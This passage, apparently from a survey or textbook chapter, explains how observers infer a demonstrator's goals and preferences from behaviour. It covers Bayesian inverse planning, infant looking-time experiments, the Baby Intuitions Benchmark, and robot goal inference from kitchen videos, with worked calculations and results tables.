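A reward function scores states or actions, so it can reward the hopping itself. It can also express trade-offs, such as wanting the bowl on the stove but not if that means breaking a mug. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Burnwal and colleagues noted. Programs can express general rules that cover objects the demonstrator has never handled, and some recent systems infer them without a list of candidates.

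An observer can't always infer a goal, even if the goal can be written down. In the original kitchen, the optimal plan for "bowl on stove" is also optimal for "bowl on stove and mug on coaster", because the mug is already on the coaster. The observed behaviour is equally likely under both goals, so only the prior can separate them.

In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) use the simplest form of goal, a single state to reach. In the ICML 2026 version, they explain that a single state can summarise many useful tasks and is easier to infer than a reward function. Their simulated agent first trains without demonstrations, choosing states it has rarely visited and learning to reach them. It also learns to estimate a goal from a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an attempt. It can then watch one demonstration, estimate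 the goal and head for it without further training.

The estimate takes account of how easy each goal is to reach:

P(goal | trajectory) ∝ P(goal) × exp(R) / Z

Here R is the total reward the trajectory earns if this is the goal, and Z is a sum over all possible trajectories, which is larger when many of them earn a high reward. Suppose a demonstration earns the same reward under two goals, but Z is 20 for the first and 4 for the second. With equal priors, the second goal is five times as probable as the first, because few trajectories would earn that much reward under it by chance.

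Without this correction, an observer may confuse where someone spends time with what she wants. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of a person who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding but does not enjoy flights twice as much as weddings. They prove that their method recovers the correct probabilities for demonstrators who follow the noisy-rational model, and that a rival method based on "forward-backward representations" can identify the wrong reward.

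The imitation method was tested on simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant", an arm that reaches for a point and an arm that pushes an object. Scores were the imitator's reward as a fraction of the expert's. The method beat the forward-backward method in every environment and came close to a perfect score on reaching. A simple baseline, which copied the action from the most similar state in the demonstration, scored below 20% in the more complex environments.

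These results show that the agent can reach the state it infers, but they are weak evidence that it distinguishes intentions from outcomes. In these tasks the expert can reach the goal and stay there, so the last state of the demonstration usually reveals the goal. In one comparison, Wantlin and colleagues replaced the goal estimate with that last state, and the agent still scored highly. They note that this would fail for a task such as tossing a ball to a certain height, where the final state may not show the goal. For the ant to imitate running and jumping, they had to add its velocity and three-dimensional position to the goal description.

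### When the demonstrator has habits

Inverse planning can infer the wrong goal if the demonstrator is less efficient than the observer assumes. The effect of β in the bowl example shows how much this assumption matters.

| β | Likelihood of stove | Likelihood of sink | Probability of stove, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
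| 2 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

If the right value for this demonstrator is 0.5 but the observer uses 2, the observer will be almost certain that the sink is not the goal, when she should still give it a one in five chance.

Changing β can account for random mistakes but not for habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who has two equally quick walking routes to the grocery shop and always takes the one through the park. If she sets off the other way, she is probably going to work. An observer who considers only travel time will miss this, because the noisy-rational rule gives equally quick routes the same probability at every value of β.

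For each candidate goal, GRAIL trains a separate policy on demonstrations by an agent pursuing that goal. It then scores the goals against a new trajectory without a planner, by comparing the observed action at each step with the action each policy predicts. Each policy's score is the negative of the average squared difference, and GRAIL selects the goal with the highest score.

Elhadad and colleagues tested three ways of training the policies on a small grid with up to six goals and on a simulated robot arm with up to four. On the grid they compared GRAIL with GRAQL, which learns how to reach each goal by trial and error and assumes the demonstrator behaves the same way. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

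| Demonstrator on the grid | Goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, range over three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a preferred route | 2 | 20–40% | about 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |
| Makes needless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42–0.47 |
| Makes needless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Efficient | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Efficient | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79–0.92 |

The perfect scores in the first row came from an easy test. The demonstrator always went north first for one goal and east first for the other, so an observer who knew this could identify the goal from the first move. The results for needless turns are more useful because they show an advantage for learning from examples when the demonstrator's habit doesn't reveal the goal. When the demonstrator was efficient and there were only two goals, assuming efficiency worked better than learning from seven examples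 per goal.

Unlike a planner, GRAIL cannot reason about a new scene. It needs labelled demonstrations of every candidate goal, and Elhadad and colleagues did not test it in new environments. If a cracker box now blocks the stove, a planner with the box in its scene model can infer that a sensible person would move it, but a policy trained in a kitchen without the box has no examples to draw on.

### When the demonstrator is mistaken

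The observer also assumes something about what the demonstrator knows. In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole environment. Ramírez and Geffner assume that both agent and observer know the complete starting state, and neither formula accounts for an agent with a false belief.

Suppose the demonstrator is taking the bowl to the sink but wrongly believes that the short route is blocked. For the sink, the observer calculates a cost of 8 with the observed steps and 5 without them, and concludes that the stove is 95% likely. But the demonstrator believes that the lowest-cost alternative has a cost of 10. With costs of 8 and 10, the likelihood for the sink is 0.88, the same as for the stove, so the two goals are equally probable. The observer's confidence in the stove is therefore unjustified, and she could not find the cause by raising or lowering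 β.

One remedy is to infer beliefs as well as goals. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to do this for simulated pedestrians. There were 24 destinations in six categories, such as food and study. Each pedestrian had stable preferences and might wrongly believe that up to five destinations were closed. The network uses a pedestrian's earlier walks to estimate what they like and which destinations they think are open. It then combines these estimates with the current path to predict where they are going.

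Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians. They compared it with an inverse-planning observer that was given the distances and used each pedestrian's past visits as its prior. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked goal was correct on new walks by the same pedestrians.

| Share of path seen | Structured network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
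| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

The network's small lead in the middle of the walk did not carry over to unfamiliar pedestrians. When these pedestrians were halfway along their paths, the network was right 36.1% of the time and inverse planning 40.4%. Inverse planning had an advantage in this test because the simulated pedestrians did follow near-shortest paths.

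It is also a weak test of the assumption about knowledge. A pedestrian who thinks the café is closed picks somewhere else and walks there efficiently, so the false belief changes the goal without making the route misleading. The network also made little use of beliefs. When Doering and colleagues edited its belief estimate so that the true destination counted as closed, the probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Removing the belief component changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

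A robustness check further weakens the case that the structured design improves accuracy. A comparison network received the same training on beliefs and preferences but did not have to base its prediction on its estimates of them. It identified the right destination 25.3% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the structured network. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that their network is competitive and has the advantage of letting a user change an estimated belief or preference and see the effect on the prediction.

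They also tested it with distractors, using walks in which a pedestrian heading for a favourite place passed within 50 metres of one they seldom wanted to visit. They stopped each walk at the closest point. Overall, the structured network ranked the true destination above the nearby one more often than two networks trained without information about beliefs and preferences, although the order of the three networks varied with the pedestrians' false beliefs. One of those two networks also received the earlier walks as input and did nearly as well, so much of the benefit may come from information about where a person usually goes.

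## Objects the demonstrator passed over

Someone who walks past a café on her way to the library probably doesn't want coffee, because she could have stopped for it. Objects that a demonstrator ignores can therefore help an observer work out her goal, as long as she could have chosen them.

### How much evidence a choice provides

Suppose a demonstrator needs a cup and takes a red one, the only cup on the table. She would take it with probability 1 whether she prefers red cups or doesn't mind which cup she uses. The likelihood ratio between these hypotheses is 1, so an observer learns nothing about her preference, even after watching her do this a hundred times.

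Now suppose there is also a blue cup, equally close. If she prefers red, she might take the red cup with probability 0.95, which allows for an occasional lapse. If she has no preference, the probability is 0.5. One choice of red has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and four in a row have a ratio of

0.95⁴ / 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.815 / 0.0625 ≈ 13

If the observer started with even odds, the probability that the demonstrator prefers red is now 13 / (13 + 1) ≈ 0.93. Her movements could be identical in the two scenes, but they are evidence of a preference only when there is a blue cup that she leaves alone.

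Distance also affects which object a demonstrator takes. Under the noisy-rational choice rule with β = 1, a demonstrator with no preference takes the closer of two cups with probability 0.88 if it saves her two steps. The table is based on the assumption that a demonstrator who prefers red still takes the red cup with probability 0.95 whenever there is a choice.

| Position of the blue cup | Probability of taking red with no preference | Likelihood ratio for one choice | Probability of a preference after one choice | After four choices |
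|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blue cup | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two steps further than red | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| As close as red | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Two steps closer than red | 0.12 | 8.0 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |

Reaching past a closer cup once is stronger evidence of a preference than choosing three times between equally close cups. Choosing the closer cup four times is hardly evidence of a preference.

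These figures compare only two explanations. If the red cup is always on the left, a demonstrator who prefers red and one who prefers whatever is on her left will make the same choices, and watching for longer won't distinguish them. The observer needs to see a choice made after the cups have changed places. If each demonstrator follows her preference 95% of the time, a reach for the red cup in its new position is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as probable from the one who prefers red.

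### Infants and the swapped toys

Woodward (1998) used this kind of swap in *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach*. As Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) describe the experiment in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, infants of 5 and 9 months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball.

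Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. If longer looking indicates surprise, the infants had expected another reach for the ball. Infants who had learned only that the hand goes left should have been more surprised by the reach for the ball, because the hand had never gone to that side.

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested whether the ignored object matters, using a box that moved by itself as the agent. Five-month-olds who had seen the box approach one of two objects looked longer when it later approached the other one. Infants who had seen it approach the same object when no other was present did not. We would expect this from the calculation with the cups, because approaching the only object available is not evidence of preferring it.

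Longer looking doesn't always indicate surprise, however. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues acknowledge, in a shorter paper with the same title as the benchmark, that infants sometimes look longer at an event because it is perceptually familiar. This is a reasonable objection to Woodward's result, since the hand's movement to the left was the familiar one. But the single-object control is a good reply, because a preference for familiar movements would not explain why it matters whether a second object was there earlier.

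An experiment by Buresh and Woodward (2007) suggests that infants attribute a preference to the person they watch, rather than learning only which toy people touch. Infants of 9 and 13 months looked longer when an actor reached for the toy she had ignored before. When a different actor appeared in the test, they showed no expectation about which toy she would choose. If they had learned only that people touch a particular toy, they should have expected the new actor to touch it too.

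### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to give infants and machines the same tests. It consists of short animations, seen from above, in which a simple shape, the agent, moves around a grid containing walls and other shapes. An observer first watches eight videos of the agent behaving consistently, then sees test videos that either fit that behavior or don't.

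| Task | The eight earlier videos | Less surprising test video | More surprising test video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Agent goes to one of two objects, in roughly the same place each time | After a swap, it goes to the same object in a new place | After a swap, it goes to the other object in the old place |
| Multi-agent | Agent chooses one of two objects, in varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
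| Inaccessible goal | Agent chooses one of two objects, in varying places | Walls enclose the preferred object, so it goes to the other | It goes to the other object although it could reach the preferred one |
| Instrumental action | Agent uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to an object | It goes to the key only if the barrier still blocks the object | It goes to the key although nothing blocks the object |
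| Efficiency | Agent goes round a wall to an object | With the wall gone, it goes straight there | With the wall gone, it takes the old detour |

Like Woodward's experiment, the preference task separates a preferred object from a preferred place. The less surprising video looks less like the earlier ones because its path and destination are both new, so a model that predicts the same movement again will get the task wrong.

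In the instrumental task, the agent uses an object only as a means to reach its goal. In all eight earlier videos, the agent picks up a triangular key, puts it in a lock to make a green barrier disappear, and then goes to its goal. An observer who copied these actions would fetch the key every time, but one who understood its purpose would ignore it when the barrier was absent or did not block the way.

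To score a model, Gandhi and colleagues take its largest prediction error in each test video. The model gets a pair of videos right if this error is larger for the more surprising one, so guessing would score 50%.

They tested three neural networks. Two learned by behaviour cloning to predict the agent's next movement, one by averaging over the earlier frames and the other by processing them in order. The third predicted the next frame of the video. They trained all three on most of the benchmark's 28,000 practice episodes, which contain only expected behaviour. The last column of the table gives the results of a Bayesian model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

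| Task, % of pairs correct | Cloning, averaged frames | Cloning, ordered frames | Video prediction | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| Instrumental action, overall | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |
| – no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
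| – harmless barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| – barrier blocks the object in one video | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The network that scored 26.3% on the preference task did much worse than guessing. It had learned that the agent prefers a place, so it usually assigned more surprise to the correct answer. The other two networks predicted that the agent would go to the closer object in about 70% of trials. They had succeeded in practice episodes where an agent chose consistently between two objects close to its starting point, but not when the agent had to travel farther.

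The overall scores for instrumental action make the networks look better than they were. With no barrier, a network can score nearly 100% by predicting that the agent will go straight to the object, without representing what the key does. That prediction is wrong when the barrier blocks the object, and the networks scored between 47.1% and 62.9% in those cases. In the practice episodes, the barrier had enclosed the agent instead of the object, which may have contributed to the low scores.

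These results are for small networks from 2021. Hein and Diepold tested a later model, a video transformer, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. It matched infants' responses more closely, although their error analysis still found problems.

### How the Bayesian model uses the ignored object

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model is a hierarchical inverse planner that learns about each agent across several videos. It estimates both the agent's goal in the current video and the longer-lasting traits behind that goal, which are its preferences among objects and how efficiently it moves.

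The model starts with no view about which of two objects an agent prefers. If the agent has chosen the same one n times out of n, and its goal was clear each time, the probability that it will choose that object again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After an agent has chosen the same object eight times, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to that object being the goal and 0.1 to the other object. If the agent chooses the same object in the test, the probability for that object rises to about 1, a change of 0.1. If it chooses the other object, the probability for that one rises to about 1, a change of 0.9. The model uses the size of this change as one measure of surprise. For a new agent, both objects start at 0.5, so either choice produces a change of 0.5.

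The model excludes unreachable objects from the possible goals and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If there are two objects and walls enclose the preferred one, the agent can choose only the other. The model then predicts that choice with certainty, so the choice gives no evidence about the agent's preferences.

The near-perfect scores are good evidence that this reasoning is enough for the benchmark, but the model's task was easier than the networks'. It received the positions and identities of the shapes as symbols, so it didn't have to recognise anything in a video. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave it the rules of the grid, including what keys do, and adjusted its surprise scores using 220 artificial episodes similar to the test.

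The model also leaves out the effect of distance on the choice of goal. It assumes that this choice depends only on preference and accessibility, and uses distance only to assess whether a path suits a goal. It would therefore infer as much about preferences from an agent that took the closest object as from one that went past that object to a distant one, even though the evidence from those two choices differs by a factor of more than seven in the cup example. Infants may do better. Gandhi and colleagues cite evidence that infants can infer how much an agent values an object from how far the agent goes or how hard it works to reach it.

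### What infants did on the same tasks

Babies passed only part of the benchmark. In Gandhi and colleagues' pilot, 24 infants aged 11 months watched the preference task over a video call. They looked for an average of 8.5 seconds when the agent switched to the other object and 5.3 seconds when it stayed with the same one. The effect was weaker when the researchers started timing at the end of each video, with averages of 5.1 and 2.9 seconds (p = .090). Some of the original difference may therefore have come from differences in video length. But timing from the end also misses any surprise while the agent is still moving, and the infants could often see where it was going well before it arrived.

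In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) then ran a larger study with a plan they had registered in advance. Fifty-eight 11-month-olds took part, and 32 completed all six tasks. A separate task tested responses to agents that were inefficient from the start. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the infants did not distinguish the two videos.

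| Task | Infants | Looked significantly longer at the more surprising video? | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48 | yes | .049 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | no | .071 |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | no | .891 |
| Efficient agent | 47 | yes | .008 |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | no | .119 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | no | .853 |

The preference result only just reached the usual .05 threshold, but the pilot and Woodward's experiment make it more convincing.

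In the multi-agent task, the infants tended to look longer at the video that should have surprised them less. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the new agent caught the infants' attention because it appeared only in that video. This is another reason to interpret looking times cautiously, since a new shape can hold an infant's attention whatever she expects it to do.

Infants may have failed the key task because they did not understand that the key removed the barrier. The key was unfamiliar, and they had no chance to handle it. By 12 months, infants understand that someone may pull a cloth to get the toy on top of it, so failure on the key task does not show that they cannot understand an action as a means.

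Stojnić and colleagues compared infants' looking times with the prediction errors of the same three kinds of network. The average discrepancy was between 0.297 and 0.492 on a standardised scale. A hypothetical model with the same prediction error for every outcome had a discrepancy of 0.143, so it was closer to the infants than any of the networks. The Bayesian model's high scores don't make it a good model of an 11-month-old either, because it gets nearly everything right on tasks where these infants showed no reliable expectation.

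More recent evidence from different tests still favours giving a system some structure for reasoning about goals. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes work from 2024 that found limitations in neural networks' ability to attribute goals. In their study of simulated pedestrians, Doering and colleagues treat an inverse planner with suitable assumptions as an approximate upper limit on their networks' accuracy.

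Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, address one of the main drawbacks of the Bayesian approach, the need to write the model by hand. Their system uses the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn written instructions and pictures into a symbolic description of the scene. An inverse planner then estimates the agent's goals and beliefs. These estimates matched human judgements better than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, GPT-4o or o3. When Ying and colleagues kept the symbolic description but had Gemini do the final inference, the match was significantly worse. They did not test the system on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

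### Distractors on the way to the target

An object that the demonstrator will ignore can mislead the observer until the demonstrator passes it. If three cafés stand between a pedestrian and the library, her first steps towards the library also take her towards all three cafés. Her route becomes evidence for the library only when she walks past a café.

Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, measured this effect in a simulation meant to inform the design of social robots. An agent searched an 11-by-11 grid for a target among three distractors and could see the target only within a 5-by-5 window. A neural network predicted which of the four objects was the target from up to five of the agent's recent steps. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

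One version of the network also learned to predict the agent's beliefs about where the target was. It trained on data from agents whose beliefs the researchers could read directly, as a robot might read its own. With objects in random positions and 300 training maps, this version was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the version without belief training.

Results differed greatly between layouts, which the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy after training on 25 maps, first without belief training and then with it. "Ahead" means the distractors were in line with the agent's future path to the target.

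| Distractors | Agent can see the target | Agent cannot see the target |
|---|---|---|
| Three already passed | 99.0% / 99.0% | 97.3% / 98.6% |
| One already passed | 96.7% / 97.7% | 81.9% / 85.3% |
| One ahead | 45.8% / 51.4% | 34.8% / 42.6% |
| Two ahead | 31.6% / 40.9% | 10.8% / 17.6% |
| Three ahead | 36.2% / 43.5% | 11.6% / 16.6% |

The highest scores are less impressive than they look, because once the agent has passed all three distractors, only one object is left. A network that ruled out every object the agent had passed would get these cases right.

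If all four objects lie along the same line, the agent's movements towards the furthest one fit all four almost equally well. An observer who recognised this would guess and be right about a quarter of the time. The network did worse than that when the agent could not see the target, which suggests that it was biased towards objects the agent would reach sooner. This bias could still be useful in general, but these test cases include only agents whose target lay beyond the distractors, where the bias can only reduce accuracy.

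Belief training helped most in these difficult layouts. With one distractor ahead, the target out of sight and 120 training maps, it raised accuracy from 35.1% to 46.3%. Bianco and Ognibene think it teaches the network to recognise when an agent is still searching, and to infer less from its path. It didn't help when data were very scarce. With five training maps, overall accuracy was 59.3% with belief training and 61.5% without it.

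### When an ignored object is not evidence

The calculation with the cups assumes that the demonstrator could see both of them. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that a jar has hidden the blue cup from the demonstrator all along. If it has, she will take the red cup every time whatever she prefers. After four choices of red, the likelihood ratio is

(0.5 × 0.815 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1.7

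The probability that she prefers red is now about 0.63 instead of 0.93. That is slightly lower than after a single choice with both cups in view.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark avoids the problem of hidden objects by assuming that agents can see over the walls. By contrast, one of the tests that Ying and colleagues used has 78 animations of a student choosing between food trucks on a campus where she cannot always see every truck. If she walks past one truck, looks round a corner and comes back to it, she probably hoped to find a truck she liked better. An observer who treated walking past as rejection would instead conclude from her return that she had changed her mind.

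An object may also be visible but out of reach. Gandhi and colleagues describe an experiment by Scott and Baillargeon (2013) in which 16-month-olds watched an agent facing two identical objects, one in a container with a lid and one in a container without. The infants expected the agent to reach for the object in the open container. Since the objects were identical, that choice could reflect only ease of access. Similarly, if the blue cup is in a locked cupboard, taking the red one is no evidence that the demonstrator prefers red.

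Finally, the demonstrator may pass over an object because she has no use for it yet, which can depend on rules the observer cannot see. Ying and colleagues tested this using a game in which a player collects coloured keys to open doors and reach a gem. They showed people the same animations with different instructions. In one version, each door needs two keys of its own colour. In another, a single key opens every door of its colour. Suppose a player picks up one red key and walks past another. If red doors need two keys, she is probably not planning to go through a red door. If one key opens every red door, she has no reason to pick up the second, so ignoring it is no evidence about where she is going.

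In the original kitchen, the demonstrator finished without moving the sugar tin. If her goal had been "bowl and sugar tin on the stove", she would have moved the tin before stopping, so the observer can reject that goal. The observer cannot reject "sugar tin to one side" on these grounds, because the tin was already there. If the recording had ended while the demonstrator was still carrying the bowl, the observer could not have rejected "bowl and sugar tin on the stove" either, since the demonstrator might still have gone back for the tin.

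## Objects the demonstrator moved for another reason

The cracker box is harder to interpret than the sugar tin because the demonstrator picked it up and it ended up on the shelf, even though she only wanted it out of the way.

### Means, ends and side effects

She moved the box on purpose, but knowing that doesn't help identify her goal. The useful distinction is between an enabling step, which she takes because it makes a later step possible or easier, and an intended result, which is a condition she wants to hold when she has finished. Clearing the path was an enabling step, and the bowl on the stove was an intended result. The box ending up on the shelf was a side effect of how she cleared the path, and she may have known it would happen without caring about it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarizes Cohen and Levesque's (1990) account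 of intention, including its point that people need not intend all the side effects they expect.

Learning from choices raises the same problem. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. They prove that a common method of learning rewards from choices can confuse the two cases even with unlimited data. In their model, people choose a step partly for what it leads to, but the method assumes they choose it only for its immediate reward.

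Mistaking a means for an end can lead to large losses. In their main example, a machine waits in a state with no reward, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, collects a large reward and goes back to waiting. Suppose the large reward is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or roughly 1 per step. If the machine mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5, it will stay there and lose 1 per step. The loss is this large only when the means is easy to maintain and the end is hard to revisit. A robot that mistakenly treats having a box on a shelf as a goal will usually just make a needless trip.

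### What a nudge would have cost

To judge whether the demonstrator wanted the box on the shelf, the observer can ask how else she could have cleared the path. Suppose that moving the bowl costs 3, nudging the box aside would have added 2, and taking it to the shelf added 4. The whole plan would then have cost 5 with a nudge, and it cost 7 with the trip to the shelf. If she wanted only the bowl on the stove, the noisy-rational rule with β = 1 gives the shelf trip a probability of

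e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.12

If she also wanted the box on the shelf, a nudge would not have been enough, so the probability of what she did is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8.4 in favour of the larger goal. An observer who began with odds of 4 to 1 against that goal should now think it about twice as likely as the smaller one.

Where the box stood and what was around it can make the same trip to the same shelf much stronger evidence of the demonstrator's goal, or no evidence at all.

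| Situation | Cheapest plan for the bowl alone | Probability of the shelf trip if only the bowl matters | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the larger goal, starting from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the way, room to nudge it | 5 | 0.12 | 8.4 | about 2 to 1 |
| Box in the way, shelf is the only free spot | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Box not in the way | 3 | 0.02 | 56 | about 14 to 1 |

When the shelf is the only free spot, the demonstrator has to use it whatever her goal is, so the observer learns nothing about the box. If another spot is free but using it would raise the plan's cost to 9, the ratio is 1.14, so the observer still learns very little.

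The result also depends on which alternatives the observer considers. If there were three equally easy places to nudge the box, the shelf trip would have a probability of 0.04 under the smaller goal, and the ratio would rise to about 23. An observer who overlooks the free space beside the box will mistake a deliberate trip to the shelf for a necessary one.

### Motion reasoning

Huang and colleagues built a system that makes this kind of comparison from video, using a method they call motion reasoning. The system shares a planning file with the robot that will later do the task. The file lists the possible predicates and each action's requirements and effects.

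The system first tracks the position and orientation of every object and cuts the video into segments that each show one object being moved. It then compares the predicates at the start and end of each segment. A predicate that has become true is the segment's task predicate. For the first move in the kitchen, this is in_storage(cracker_box).

Next, the system checks whether the object's new position opens a path for a later movement. If it does, the segment also achieves a motion predicate, here "the cracker box is out of the bowl's way". The planning file doesn't contain this condition. Its only requirement for moving the bowl to the stove is that the person is holding the bowl.

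Some segments are easy to interpret. If moving an object makes a task predicate true and opens no path, the system takes the task predicate as intended. If the move opens a path without making any task predicate true, the system concludes that the demonstrator was clearing the way. The cracker box does both, so the system has to decide which of the two explains its movement better. It scores each candidate g with a formula from earlier work on making robots' movements easy to interpret:

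P(path | g) ∝ exp(−[C(s→q) + C\*(q→g) − C\*(s→g)])

Here s is where the box started and q is where it ended. C(s→q) is the cost of the path it took, C\*(q→g) is the lowest cost of moving it from q to a position that satisfies g, and C\*(s→g) is the lowest cost of satisfying g from the start. The expression in square brackets is therefore the effort the demonstrator wasted if her goal was g. The system multiplies each score by a prior and picks the candidate with the higher result.

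Many positions can satisfy either predicate, so there is no single destination to measure to. Huang and colleagues use RRT\*, a motion planner that grows a tree of random collision-free movements and keeps replacing its paths with shorter ones. For the task predicate, the planner looks for a short path into the storage area. For the motion predicate, it looks for a short path that takes the box clear of the convex hull of the bowl's later path, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains that path.

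Suppose that the cheapest path to the shelf costs 4, the cheapest path out of the bowl's way costs 2, and the demonstrator's actual path cost 4.5. Both predicates hold at the end, so C\*(q→g) is 0 for each, and the scores are

box on shelf: exp(−[4.5 + 0 − 4]) ≈ 0.61

box out of the way: exp(−[4.5 + 0 − 2]) ≈ 0.08

The first score is e² ≈ 7.4 times the second, close to the 8.4 from the calculation with whole plans. If the demonstrator had carried the box along a meandering path with a cost of 6, the scores would have fallen to 0.14 and 0.02, but the ratio would still be 7.4 because the cost of the observed path appears in both scores and cancels out.

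Huang and colleagues argue that the demonstrator's movements reveal an intention that her high-level actions leave ambiguous. But because of the cancellation, the box's exact route makes no difference when both predicates hold at the end. With equal priors, the system then chooses the predicate that was harder to achieve from the start. The bowl's route still matters because it determines how far the box had to move.

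In the last stage, pooling, the system collects the task predicates it has classified as intended and drops any that are preconditions for later intended ones. In one video, a person pours tinned spam into a bowl, moves the cracker box, puts the bowl on the stove to cook the spam, and moves the bowl back to the work surface. In the planning file, food cooks only when its bowl is on the stove, so the system treats "bowl on stove" as a means to "spam cooked" and removes it. Pooling handles enabling steps that the file lists, and the motion predicate handles one kind that the file omits. If a cook also wanted to leave the bowl on the stove to keep warm, pooling would wrongly drop that condition.

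### Results from the mock kitchen

The 2019 experiment used 24 cooking tasks. Each task had one of two ingredients and one of three blocking objects (a cracker box, a mustard bottle or a sugar box). The object obstructed either the pouring or the cooking, and moving it to a new region was part of the goal in half of the tasks. Huang and colleagues filmed four demonstrations of each task, making 96 videos, and excluded those missing too many object positions. Ten times, they randomly split the tasks into 12 for training and 12 for testing. Their own system used the training tasks only to choose its settings.

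They measured precision, the share of predicates in the inferred goal that belong to the true goal, and recall, the share of predicates in the true goal that the system found. In the original kitchen, an end-state copier who lists four predicates, including the only two intended ones, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Her F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.67. A separate F1 score covers only predicates about the blocking object. The strictest measure, exact success, counts a goal as correct only if it contains every intended predicate and no others.

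| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, blocking object | Exact success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every predicate true at the end | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.0 |
| Every task predicate achieved, with pooling | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graphical model | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Motion reasoning without the motion predicate | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
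| Full motion reasoning | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

End-state copying, shown in the first row, found nearly every intended predicate, but more than two thirds of the predicates it listed were unintended, and it never got a goal exactly right. Among the rival methods, the graphical model, which learned how often particular changes accompany particular goals, most often got the goal exactly right. It and the neural network had fewer than 50 training videos, so the comparison gives little indication of how well learned methods would do with more data.

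Huang and colleagues report a gain in success of "over 20%", which is the 21-percentage-point difference between their system and the graphical model. The version without the motion predicate is a better comparison for judging what that predicate contributes. That version checks only whether the object took an efficient enough path to satisfy the task predicate, so it cannot infer that someone was clearing the way. Adding the motion predicate raised exact success by 18 points and more than doubled F1 on the blocking object, from 0.35 to 0.76, which is good evidence that the system was distinguishing obstacles from targets.

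Even so, it got more than half of the goals wrong, and the blocking object probably didn't cause all of these errors. An observer whose only mistake was always counting the blocking object's new position as intended would be exactly right in at least half of the tasks. The method in the second row does count it but scored only 0.24, so it must have made other mistakes. Both methods use the same tracked positions, so errors in tracking or segmentation could affect either.

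Huang and colleagues also gave an inferred goal to a robot arm in a real kitchen. The demonstrator had moved a sugar box out of the way to cook spam. In the new kitchen the sugar box was not in the way, and the robot cooked the spam without moving the box. They present this as an example and give no success rate.

### Demonstrators who tidy as they go

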